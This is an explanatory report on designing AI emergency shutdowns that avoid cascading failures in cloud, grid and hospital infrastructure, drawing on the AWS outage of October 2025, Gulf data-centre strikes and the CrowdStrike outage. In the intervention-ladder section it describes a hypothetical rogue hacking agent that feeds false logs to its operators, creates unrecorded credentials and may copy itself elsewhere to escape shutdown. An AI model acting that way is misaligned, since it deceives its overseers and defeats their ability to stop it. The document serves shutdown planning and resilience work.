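# Designing AI emergency shutdowns that avoid cascading failures in dependent infrastructure

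## What an emergency shutdown of AI would switch off

An AI emergency shutdown is a rapid, forced stop of an AI system that people believe is causing or threatening serious harm. It can be as small as closing one customer's account or as large as cutting the power to an entire site. Refineries and chemical plants have long had similar safety systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses that comparison to explain what lawmakers now want for AI. For example, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, described in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Some other proposals would let government officials order a shutdown.

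A refinery's safety system stops only the refinery, but an AI system may share its building with other companies' software, its cloud provider with hospitals and railways, and its underlying model with many thousands of businesses. A dependant is any organisation or service that stops or degrades when the computing it relies on stops. A cascading failure occurs when a dependant's failure brings down other things. Whether a shutdown starts one depends largely on which computing it switches off, and therefore on how the computing is laid out.

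### Data centres, regions and control planes

A data centre is a building full of servers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Cloud companies rent out these servers, often sharing one machine among several customers.

The largest cloud companies group nearby data centres into regions and run each region as a unit. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, each region has at least three availability zones (AWS, 2024). A zone is one or more data centres with power, cooling and network links separate from those of other zones. Zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometres apart, far enough that a fire or flood should strike only one, but close enough to synchronise copies of data within milliseconds. The trade publication TechChannel counts 123 AWS zones in 39 regions.

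This layout protects customers against accidents up to a certain size. If a service needs six servers to handle its traffic, AWS advises running nine, three in each of three zones, so that six survive the loss of any one zone. This costs 50% more than running six. Surviving the loss of a region takes far more, because the customer needs a second copy of the whole system elsewhere, regular practice in switching to it, and some tolerance for lost data, since AWS's copies between regions lag behind the originals. AWS believes that most customers can meet their goals inside a single region. Careful customers have therefore prepared for a forced stop of one zone, but probably not for one of a whole region.

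The control plane is the set of systems that create, configure and direct computing resources. It launches new virtual servers, for example, while the work a server does once it is running is part of the data plane. AWS designs the data plane to keep working when the control plane fails. Disabling a region's control plane would therefore leave an AI running there, while everyone else, including the people trying to contain it, lost the ability to create, change or delete anything in the region.

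A few control planes also serve many regions from one place. AWS's identity service issues and withdraws credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software act. Its only control plane for AWS's ordinary commercial regions is in us-east-1, in northern Virginia. The control plane for AWS's public address-book service, which directs internet traffic to the right machines, is there too. An operator who switched off us-east-1 first would lose the usual means of deleting a rogue agent's AWS credentials in Oregon or Frankfurt. Dependants in those regions would keep their running servers but could not edit their address records to send users elsewhere.

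### Where the AI is

Developers use computing both to train AI models and to serve them. In training, thousands of chips work together to build a model, adjusting it after each round of predictions. Serving means running the finished model to answer requests. Halting training mostly delays the developer and costs it money, while halting serving cuts off whoever is using the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving needs far less computing than training. Many more places could therefore run a given system than could have trained it, and they tend to be smaller and harder for outsiders to spot.

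The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres, mostly from satellite images and permits. It estimates their combined capacity at 15.7 gigawatts for the computers alone and 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing. Some of these campuses do little besides AI. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* contrasts the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which joins hundreds of thousands of chips into one machine, with ordinary cloud data centres, which run many small, independent jobs such as websites and email.

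Shutting down a campus like that should not affect other people's websites, but it could interrupt their AI services, because a campus dedicated to AI may run models for customers as well as train them. Microsoft built Fairwater for both purposes, and Amazon reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the giant Project Rainier cluster to train Claude and serve it to customers.

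Other sites run both AI and ordinary cloud computing. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) cites research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google's cluster around Columbus, Ohio, exceeds one gigawatt, of which about 500 megawatts goes to AI. Cutting off the whole cluster would thus stop roughly as much ordinary cloud computing as AI.

AI also runs in ordinary shared cloud regions. AWS sells access to Claude and other models through its Bedrock service, and according to its documentation, AWS may process a request to one Claude model from the Ohio region in Ohio, northern Virginia or Oregon. *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) announced an option that spreads requests over regions worldwide. This routing gives customers more capacity, but it also means that closing one region to stop a model may only move the requests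 to another.

It is unclear how much AI computing takes place at dedicated sites and how much at shared ones. When Epoch AI opened its database, the 13 large American sites then in it held about 15% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The database has grown since, so the share in known campuses must be higher now, but companies publish little about where the rest is. A single developer can use every category of site. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic obtains computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, distributes work among them with its own software, and plans data centres of its own on leased sites. A site's owner and user can also be different firms. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user, so the firm that can cut the power there is not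 the firm that knows what the model is doing.

### A ladder of interventions

Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues instead arrange the possible responses to a loss of control as a ladder of six rungs. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

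| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm deploying the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily from the network; revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds keys or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
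| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Compel others to cut the network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared buildings | Many private firms must act, and one missed path is enough |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site going, or the AI moves to computers abroad |

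Colgan and colleagues illustrate how the upper rungs might fail. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation centre, a building where many companies house their machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It feeds the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing, and it creates credentials that nobody has on record. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted copy. The agent can then be shut off only through the building, its network links or its power.

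The ladder makes most sense for a moderately dangerous system in a known place, like this one. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can copy itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. They regard a grid cut as a weak backstop in any case, partly because they doubt that US officials could lawfully order one in time.

Feldgoise and colleagues add that each level of intervention has its own owners, who have the technical control to carry out an order and can act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Hall interviewed, suggests controlling individual chips, each of which would run only while it kept receiving a regular signal from the authorities.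 Broader actions do more collateral damage, so Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever issues the order to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, find out who its owner is and how to reach them, and decide how to verify that it worked.

Comparing the two schemes suggests that the height of a rung is a poor measure of the harm to bystanders. Colgan and colleagues call cutting power the least precise and costliest response, which is surely right for a colocation centre full of unrelated tenants. But shutting down a popular model (rung 3) could affect more people than shutting down a campus that only trains models (rung 4), and unplugging one tenant's network cable, even under compulsion, might affect nobody else. The damage depends on how much else a response switches off, while the ladder ranks responses by how far removed they are from the developer's own controls.

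These are all local measures. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. Worldwide steps, such as shutting down the internet, are a separate question from stopping a particular site safely.

### Three kinds of dependence

Some dependants rely on the AI model itself. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, a step Converge Digest called sudden. No building lost power, but anyone whose product ran on those models had to find a substitute. Many customers can be exposed in this way. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that over 100,000 customers ran Claude on Bedrock alone. It also sells Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, which helps customers if their cloud provider fails but not if the model itself is no longer available. In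 that case, their fallback (the substitute they use when a service stops) has to be an older model, a competitor's model or people.

Other dependants may not use AI at all but rent computing in the same cloud region. The AWS outage of October 2025, which began in us-east-1, showed how wide this group is. Analysts at theCUBE Research concluded that even customers who had spread their systems carefully across several zones had no protection, because the zones relied on the same control-plane systems for identity and for finding one another. A shutdown that damaged those shared systems would presumably have the same effect.

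The electricity grid also depends on its large customers, so a shutdown can affect households that use neither the AI nor the cloud. Generators on an alternating-current grid spin in step, and the current they produce cycles 50 or 60 times a second, depending on the country. This rate, called the grid frequency, falls when demand exceeds supply, because the extra load slows the generators, and rises when supply exceeds demand. Operators keep it within a narrow band by continually adjusting generation. If it strays too far, protective equipment disconnects power stations or customers, which can make the imbalance worse. When a data center campus drawing 1,000 megawatts suddenly disconnects, supply exceeds demand by 1,000 megawatts and the frequency rises.

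Most data centres have batteries that take over the instant the grid supply fails, and generators that start soon afterwards and run for as long as the fuel lasts. Colgan and colleagues count two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. Cutting the grid supply to such a site could leave the AI running and still cause a sudden loss of load on the grid.

Not every site works this way. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company left out generators and battery backup for the AI chips at its Fairwater campus near Atlanta because the local grid is reliable enough without them. A power cut there would presumably stop the chips within moments. Epoch AI puts the site's computing capacity at 636 megawatts. Before choosing rung 6, officials would therefore need to know how each building gets its power and whether its storage and network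 equipment has backup that the chips lack.

### How infrastructures depend on one another

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) is the source of the standard vocabulary for such links. Petit and Lewis (2015) stress its distinction between a dependency, which runs one way, and an interdependency, in which each infrastructure relies on the other. A clinic that keeps its records in the cloud has a dependency. A utility and a cloud region are interdependent if the utility runs its control software in that region and also supplies the region's electricity. A failure in either can then spread to the other and back.

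Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sort interdependencies into four types, which can overlap. In a physical interdependency, each side needs the other's material output, as when a railway delivers coal to a power station that supplies the railway with electricity. The grid's dependence on a data centre fits this definition a little awkwardly, because the grid needs the data centre's load not to disappear without warning but receives no output from it.

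A cyber interdependency is a reliance on information. Power grids and railways, for example, need data from computerised control systems to work. Most of the harm from stopping a shared cloud region would spread through such links, as would the harm from withdrawing a model that other software calls on.

Systems can be geographically interdependent just by being close together, even if they exchange nothing. For example, one explosion could cut both a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge. An AI cluster and a hospital's servers may sit in the same building and exchange no data, but an order to shut the building would take both offline, as a fire would.

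Logical interdependency covers every other kind of link, chiefly those that run through human decisions. For example, cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads and causes congestion. Similarly, if a widely used model were withdrawn, its customers could all turn to rival models at once, and the rivals might not have enough capacity. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that rapid growth in consumer use had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours, and the rush after a shutdown would be far more sudden than that growth. A shutdown order could therefore slow the service of a competitor's customers, even though the order had nothing to do with them.

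## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a software fault emptied one entry in an address list, and large parts of AWS's us-east-1 region in northern Virginia worked badly or not at all for the next fourteen and a half hours. The outage involved no power cut or loss of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure almost minute by minute, so the outage is a good case for studying what else stops when a region's shared systems stop, and why they are slow to come back. Times here are in Pacific time, as in AWS's summary, which is three hours behind Virginia.

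### An empty address record

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run its own services. To connect to it, a program first looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. In each region, a large fleet of load balancers distributes incoming requests to DynamoDB, and AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for these load balancers.

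Software keeps these records current. One component, the Planner, regularly produces a plan of which load balancers should receive traffic, and another, the Enactor, copies the plan into the address book. Three Enactors run independently in three availability zones, so updates continue if one zone fails.

On the night of 19 October one Enactor fell far behind. An Enactor checks only once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the plan in force. The slow Enactor had passed that check, but its plan went out of date while it retried its updates. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere and began deleting old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address from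 the record. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. The fault needed two Enactors working at once, so the redundancy that protected DynamoDB against losing a zone also made this failure possible.

From 11:48 pm, nothing could open a new connection to DynamoDB in the region through its public address. Several other AWS services also failed because they store their working data in DynamoDB. The service that issues temporary credentials returned errors until 1:19 am. Customers of Lambda, which runs short pieces of code on demand, could not create or update their functions. Callers to call centres that use Amazon Connect heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

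Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage, which is how AWS designed the data plane to behave. An AI already running on them would probably have kept running too, unless its own software depended on DynamoDB.

### Why the repair did not end the outage

Engineers found the DNS fault within 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 am, 2 hours and 37 minutes into an outage that lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. The original fault therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the outage.

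| Pacific time | Hours since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | 0:00 | DynamoDB's regional address record goes empty |
| 12:38 am | 0:50 | Engineers identify the DNS fault |
| 1:15 am | 1:27 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools |
| 2:25 am | 2:37 | Engineers restore all DNS records, but new virtual servers still fail to launch |
| 4:14 am | 4:26 | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the software that manages physical servers |
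| 5:28 am | 5:40 | That software regains control of every physical server |
| 6:21 am | 6:33 | A backlog of network settings leaves new virtual servers without connections |
| 9:36 am | 9:48 | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 am | 10:48 | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed again |
| 11:23 am | 11:35 | Engineers start to lift the limits on requests |
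| 1:50 pm | 14:02 | Launches of virtual servers return to normal |
| 2:20 pm | 14:32 | The last major services recover |

The outage's end time is a little arbitrary. Amazon said publicly that all AWS services were back to normal by 3:01 pm, but some customers of the data-analysis service Redshift waited until 4:05 am the next day for service to be restored.

Most of the delay came from recovery congestion. When a service comes back after an outage, everything that was waiting for it returns at once and can overload it again.

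In us-east-1, the DynamoDB failure spread first to the software that manages the physical machines behind EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. Each manager holds a lease on every machine it controls, and must check in with the machine every few minutes to keep that lease. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. EC2 will not place a new virtual server on a machine without a lease, so customers who asked for servers received a message that the region had insufficient capacity.

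At 2:25 am the managers began to renew leases across the whole fleet. The queue was so long that requests expired before the managers could complete them, and every expired request led to another attempt. For illustration, suppose a manager can process 1,000 leases a minute and a request expires after five minutes. If 3,000 machines need leases at once, they all have them within three minutes. If 50,000 need them, the first 5,000 succeed and the other 45,000 requests expire while they wait. Their replacements join the queue behind the expired requests, which take 45 minutes to clear, so the replacements expire too. The manager then runs at full capacity but renews no leases, and it cannot recover until someone empties the queue or reduces the flow into it.

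AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this state, which AWS calls congestive collapse. At 4:14 am, after trying several other remedies, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which cleared the queues. Every machine had a lease again 74 minutes later, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

The congestion then moved to the system that distributes network settings, which had a night's worth of changes to process. A new virtual server needs these settings before it can communicate. Customers could launch servers from 5:28 am, although the limits blocked many requests, and for several hours many of the new servers could not connect to anything.

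Those half-connected servers then disrupted the load balancers. A monitoring system tests each load balancer and the servers behind it, and takes any that fail out of the address book. It was testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed one test, passed the next, and was repeatedly removed and restored. The extra testing slowed the monitoring system down, which triggered an automatic failover that withdrew capacity when customers were already short of it. When engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 am, the healthy equipment returned to service.

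When Lambda had too few servers, Amazon's engineers delayed jobs that could wait so that they could run those with someone waiting for a response. They finished the delayed jobs by 2:15 pm, and lifted EC2's limits only once launch requests had stabilised.

A region restarting after an AI emergency shutdown would probably have a harder recovery than AWS did in October, when customers' existing servers kept running. After a full stop, every physical machine would need a lease, every virtual server would need network settings and every load balancer would need to pass its tests, all within the same few hours. AWS has since promised to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue, test EC2's recovery procedure at scale, and cap the capacity that a load balancer can withdraw during a failover. These are sensible repairs to the faults that AWS found, but a restart from a complete stop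 might uncover others.

### Customers outside Virginia

The outage also affected customers with no systems in us-east-1. For about an hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to AWS's management console, the website they use to control their systems, even to work in other regions. The failure affected those who signed in with an account's master credentials and those whose organisations handled sign-in through AWS's general sign-in address.

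Until 1:20 am, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries with credentials from AWS's identity service, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in northern Virginia. Customers who used accounts local to their own database were unaffected.

The third example is the customer support site, which switched to another region as planned. A subsystem that holds account details then returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that subsystem if it failed to respond, but had not planned for invalid responses. Customers could not open a support case until 2:40 am.

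AWS acknowledged these links during the outage. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) quotes its statement that "global services and features that rely on US-EAST-1" had recovered by about 3 am. Problems in shared internal systems had disrupted the region before. The December 2021 disruption involved an internal network that, according to AWS (2021), carries monitoring, authorisation and parts of EC2's control plane. In July 2024, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*, one internal unit of a data-streaming service deteriorated and disrupted Lambda, Redshift and several other services for almost seven hours.

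The sign-in failure matters most for anyone trying to contain an AI. If officials have to stop us-east-1 in Virginia, teams working in other regions should already be signed in by a route that does not pass through that region.

### Hospitals, transport and public services

The outage disrupted more than a thousand websites and applications, including banks, government services and schools' software, according to MedCity News' *The Blast Radius Problem* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists the payment app Venmo and two AI services, ChatGPT and Perplexity, among those affected. An ordinary cloud failure can therefore make AI services unavailable, and an order to shut down AI can likewise disrupt other cloud services.

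The best evidence on hospitals comes from England. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* lists nine National Health Service (NHS) trusts and hospitals presumed to have been affected. One of them, Central and North West London NHS Foundation Trust, confirmed that it was affected and had temporarily "lost power to desktops". System C, which supplies software to 400 customers in the NHS, private healthcare and social care, confirmed problems with some of its services. NHS England said that the outage was not affecting national services. These reports do not measure harm to patients, which is much better documented for the failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024.

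Evidence on transport is weaker. Built In's *AWS Went Down* names the airline Delta and the ride-hailing company Uber among thousands of affected companies, but being named can mean anything from a grounded aircraft to a faulty app. For Starbucks, which is also named, a photograph in Riddle and O'Brien's *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’* (2025) shows only that customers could not order by phone. It is unclear whether any electricity or water company lost a system it needed to operate.

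Some dependants recovered quickly. *Major AWS Outage (US-East)* (2025), a log kept by UNC Chapel Hill ITS, records the incident as resolved at 4:39 am Pacific time, while EC2's managers were still recovering their leases. The university presumably needed DynamoDB and the services built on it, but not new servers. Organisations that add servers every morning as their users log on would have waited much longer. An official predicting the harm from a shutdown would therefore have to ask dependants both whether and how they use a region.

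### How concentrated the cloud is

Built In puts AWS's share of the cloud market at about 30%, well ahead of Microsoft and Google, but does not explain how it got the figure. Market share usually measures spending, which is a poor guide to how much people depend on a service. A hospital's patient records, for example, may cost far less to host than a video service. InfoQ (2025) calls northern Virginia AWS's most popular region, but popularity does not show how many critical services run there either.

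Financial regulators have started to list critical technology suppliers. In July 2026 the UK brought Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle under direct oversight as critical suppliers to its financial sector, as KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reports, and EU regulators designated 19 technology companies in 2025. The UK said it acted because an outage at one provider could disrupt many firms at once. The lists reflect regulators' judgements about which suppliers matter to banks, and do not count the hospitals, railways or utilities that depend on each provider. They also lack the regional detail that an official deciding whether to switch off us-east-1 would want.

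Counting direct customers would also miss many of the organisations that depend on a cloud provider. System C appears once in a provider's accounts, however many hospitals and care homes use its software. A hospital may not know which cloud region its supplier uses.

### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The largest regional failure of 2026 had a physical cause. In early March, at the start of the war between Iran and the US and Israel, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged another in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The Stack reports that the fire department shut off both the grid supply and the generators at one of the Emirati sites. An order to stop a data centre by force would involve similar steps, although the fire department was responding to a fire.

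AWS's notices, reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption*, described two of the three Emirati zones as significantly impaired. The third kept running, but some services there were affected because they depended on the other two. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports disruption to services including banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

Recovery took months, compared with hours for the Virginia outage. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and had stopped billing customers there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. In May, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) warned customers that workloads in Bahrain were not running and could not be moved to another region. In September, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas,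 2026) reported that AWS could not restore any data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Most customers resumed operations by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. A deliberate shutdown should allow a better recovery than a drone strike, because it can leave storage intact and, unless the power is cut abruptly, give customers time to copy their data.

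### What several zones, regions or providers can survive

After the Virginia outage, InfoQ reports, engineers debated redundancy, designs that span several regions, and leaving the public cloud altogether. The protection each arrangement gives depends on what fails, and its cost depends on how many servers it needs. A customer with n equal sites who wants full service after losing k of them needs n/(n − k) times the servers that the load requires, because the remaining n − k sites must carry the whole load. With three zones, a customer needs 1.5 times the servers to survive the loss of one zone, the arrangement that AWS advises, and three times to survive the loss of two, as in the Emirates. With two regions, a customer needs twice the servers to survive the loss of one region, or three times if each region must also survive the loss of a zone.

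Spare capacity also has to be available when many customers need it at once. On 20 October 2026, a year to the day after the worst of the Virginia outage, an underground cable fault cut the supply to a data centre in Google's London region. Its generators did not start, because a control system detected voltage on a line that engineers had disconnected for repairs. The batteries lasted about seven minutes. Google Cloud (2026) gives two main reasons why the trouble spread to the region's other two zones. Displaced work exhausted their capacity, so some customers who had paid for a standby in another zone could not start it. Parts of the region's control plane also depended on systems in the zone that had lost power. For a while customers had difficulty creating, changing or deleting some resources, including in zones that still had power.

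A few services failed for separate reasons. Apigee X, which manages traffic between companies' software, keeps three copies of its data in three zones and needs two of them to work. For some customers, a scheduling mistake had put two copies in the zone that lost power, so the service returned errors for more than seven hours. Bigtable, a database, worked as designed, and customers with copies in several zones switched over automatically.

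The same automatic rerouting would complicate a shutdown. Google's data-processing service sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute of the failure. If an AI agent could still submit jobs to the region, cutting the power to its building without first closing its account might only move it to another zone. Human error can also widen the damage. During an earlier failure of a London zone, Google Cloud engineers meant to steer internal traffic away from one zone but accidentally steered it away from all three.

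The data halls in London were without power for 80 minutes, but the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes. Storage devices that had lost power without warning needed lengthy recovery, and engineers held back other services until enough storage had recovered for traffic to return gradually. Even a three-millisecond dip in the supply to a data centre in the Netherlands led to an outage of nearly 15 hours in July 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026). The site lost cooling, and staff had to switch off servers, storage and network equipment to protect them from the heat, as w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud's Netherlands zone* (2026) describes.

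Using several regions would have protected many customers in October 2025. Customers who kept synchronised copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still read and write to those copies, though the copies in Virginia lagged behind until 2:32 am. Using several regions does not help against a fault that the provider has installed everywhere. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for organisations in more than 70 countries (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden defect in its gateway servers, which stopped responding under heavy load. As servers dropped out, the system automatically shifted their traffic elsewhere, which presumably pushed other servers towards the same failure.

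The outage affected hospitals, public transport agencies and schools, and some courts had to delay cases. Organisations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own machines were unaffected. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists police departments, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. If an AI emergency came during an outage like that, or if the shutdown itself caused one, the people handling it would need another way to reach each other.

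| Arrangement | Servers, as a multiple of the load | Should survive | Does not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three zones, able to lose one | 1.5 | Loss of one zone, if the others have room | Failure of a shared regional service; loss of two zones |
| Three zones, able to lose two | 3 | Loss of two zones | Failure of a shared regional service |
| One region, with backups in another | About 1, plus storage | Loss of the region, after a long interruption and with some recent data missing | An emergency in which every hour counts |
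| Two regions of one provider | 2 to 3 | Loss of either region | A defect or control plane that both regions share |
| Two providers | 2 to 3, plus the work of building everything twice | Failure or closure of one provider | Failure of an outside supplier that uses only one of them |

Using two cloud providers gives the widest protection, but probably few customers will pay for it. The customer needs extra servers and, harder still, must write and maintain software for two sets of databases, identity systems and tools, and practise switching between them. Outages are also expensive. Haranas cites a survey by the Uptime Institute in which 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage at more than $100,000, and an estimate from the software company New Relic of $1.85 million an hour for an outage with a high business impact. At that rate, fourteen and a half hours would cost about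 $27 million, enough to pay for many spare servers. But these figures measure lost business, and most of a hospital's losses are of other kinds. A hospital's cheapest protection may be a local copy of its records and staff who have practised working without the cloud.

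## Hospitals in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Researchers in California were already scanning the networks of American hospitals when a faulty CrowdStrike software update caused outages in July 2024, so there is much better data on its effects than on those of the AWS failure in Virginia in October 2025. Some hospitals lost systems in the AWS failure too, but nobody seems to have measured how many, or for how long.

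### A crash on customers' own machines

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that many companies and hospitals run on their Windows computers to detect attacks. Just after midnight Eastern time on 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon an update with 21 input fields, but the program expected 20. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the mismatch made Falcon read memory outside its own data, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike corrected the update 78 minutes later. Restarting repaired many computers, but others crashed again before they could download the correction, and someone had to go to each one and delete a file by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of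 Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The CrowdStrike update disabled customers' machines, including Windows servers that some of them rented in the cloud, but it did not cause a cloud region to fail. The cloud providers' buildings, power and control planes kept working. Hicks (2024) explains in *Unpacking the CrowdStrike Update, Azure Outage, & More* that the outage in Microsoft's Azure cloud at about the same time was a separate event.

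The CrowdStrike outage crashed hospital computers. If a cloud region were closed, the computers on the wards would start normally but have nothing to connect to. Staff have to work without their records in both cases, so the CrowdStrike outage is a fair guide to the first day of a cloud shutdown. The repair would be different, because a hospital's technicians can fix a crashed desktop but cannot restart a cloud provider's data centre.

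### What the scans found

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) monitored hospitals from outside with a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours, the system tries each hospital's internet addresses and counts how many respond. It treats a hospital as disrupted if the number differs from its two-week average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, it also contacts the access points through which outside software reads patient records in Epic, a widely used record system.

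Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption immediately after the update. The address scans alone found 460 of these hospitals, the record scans alone found 206, and both methods found 93. This small overlap suggests that each method misses many disruptions, or that the two detect different kinds.

Most outages were short. The record scans lost contact with 52 healthcare organisations, which run 299 hospitals, for a median of 5.1 hours. In the address scans, about 58% of the affected hospitals seem to have recovered within six hours, and about 8% took more than 48 hours. Scans more than two hours apart cannot time a short outage precisely.

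Tully and colleagues also tried to identify what had gone offline. Four researchers looked up 1,098 services one by one and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including portals where staff view records, systems for viewing scans, and fetal monitoring. Another 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff rotas and networked printers, and 58 supported research. The remaining 57% either had no bearing on care, like donation pages, or the researchers could not identify them. Counting every offline service would therefore exaggerate the clinical loss.

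The scans cannot show whether staff had a way around a failed system. The link to CrowdStrike rests on timing, but the timing is persuasive, since the record scans registered 128 outages that day, against an average of six a day in the previous fortnight. The sample covers only organisations that use Epic, so the 34% may not hold for all American hospitals. Tully and colleagues also warn that their method is less able to detect cloud-hosted services. That is a serious gap for planning an AI shutdown, because those are the services that closing a cloud region would stop.

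### Which functions stop and which continue

ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in rural North Carolina, kept its record system running all night but lost most of the machines staff used to reach it. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports crashes on 8,647 of about 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but 729 needed a technician. Meanwhile, nurses could give medication using mobile phones the group had issued a few months earlier, many of which still worked. Most devices were back within 24 hours.

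Dennis and colleagues, who work at ECU Health, say that operations there continued as usual. They attribute this partly to the outage happening at night, when few people were using the record system and many of the servers that deliver it were idle and so did not crash. Even so, two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive in charge.

When 45,000 of its computers crashed, Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled all non-urgent surgery, procedures and appointments but stayed open for patients who could not wait, according to Advisory Board (2024). This is an example of graceful degradation, which means giving up functions in a planned order so that the essential ones last longest.

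More detail comes from ransomware attacks, which tend to last longer and may also destroy data. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries and Reddit posts by patients and staff. Most of the following table comes from that review.

| Function | When the computing stops | Fallback | Weak point |
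|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Staff lose access at once | Paper; offline copies | Missing allergies and drug histories |
| Laboratory | Results arrive late | Telephone calls; messengers on foot | Thousands of results a day; mislabelled samples |
| Imaging | Surgeons cannot see earlier scans | Postponing treatment; transferring patients | Emergencies in which neither is possible |
| Medication | Electronic orders and dispensing cabinets can fail | Handwritten orders | No automatic prompts for dose or allergy |
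| Bedside devices | Remote monitoring and call alarms can fail | Staff watching in person; handbells | Too few staff to watch everyone |
| Radiotherapy and chemotherapy | Treatment may stop for days | Another hospital; doses worked out again | Lost records of earlier doses |
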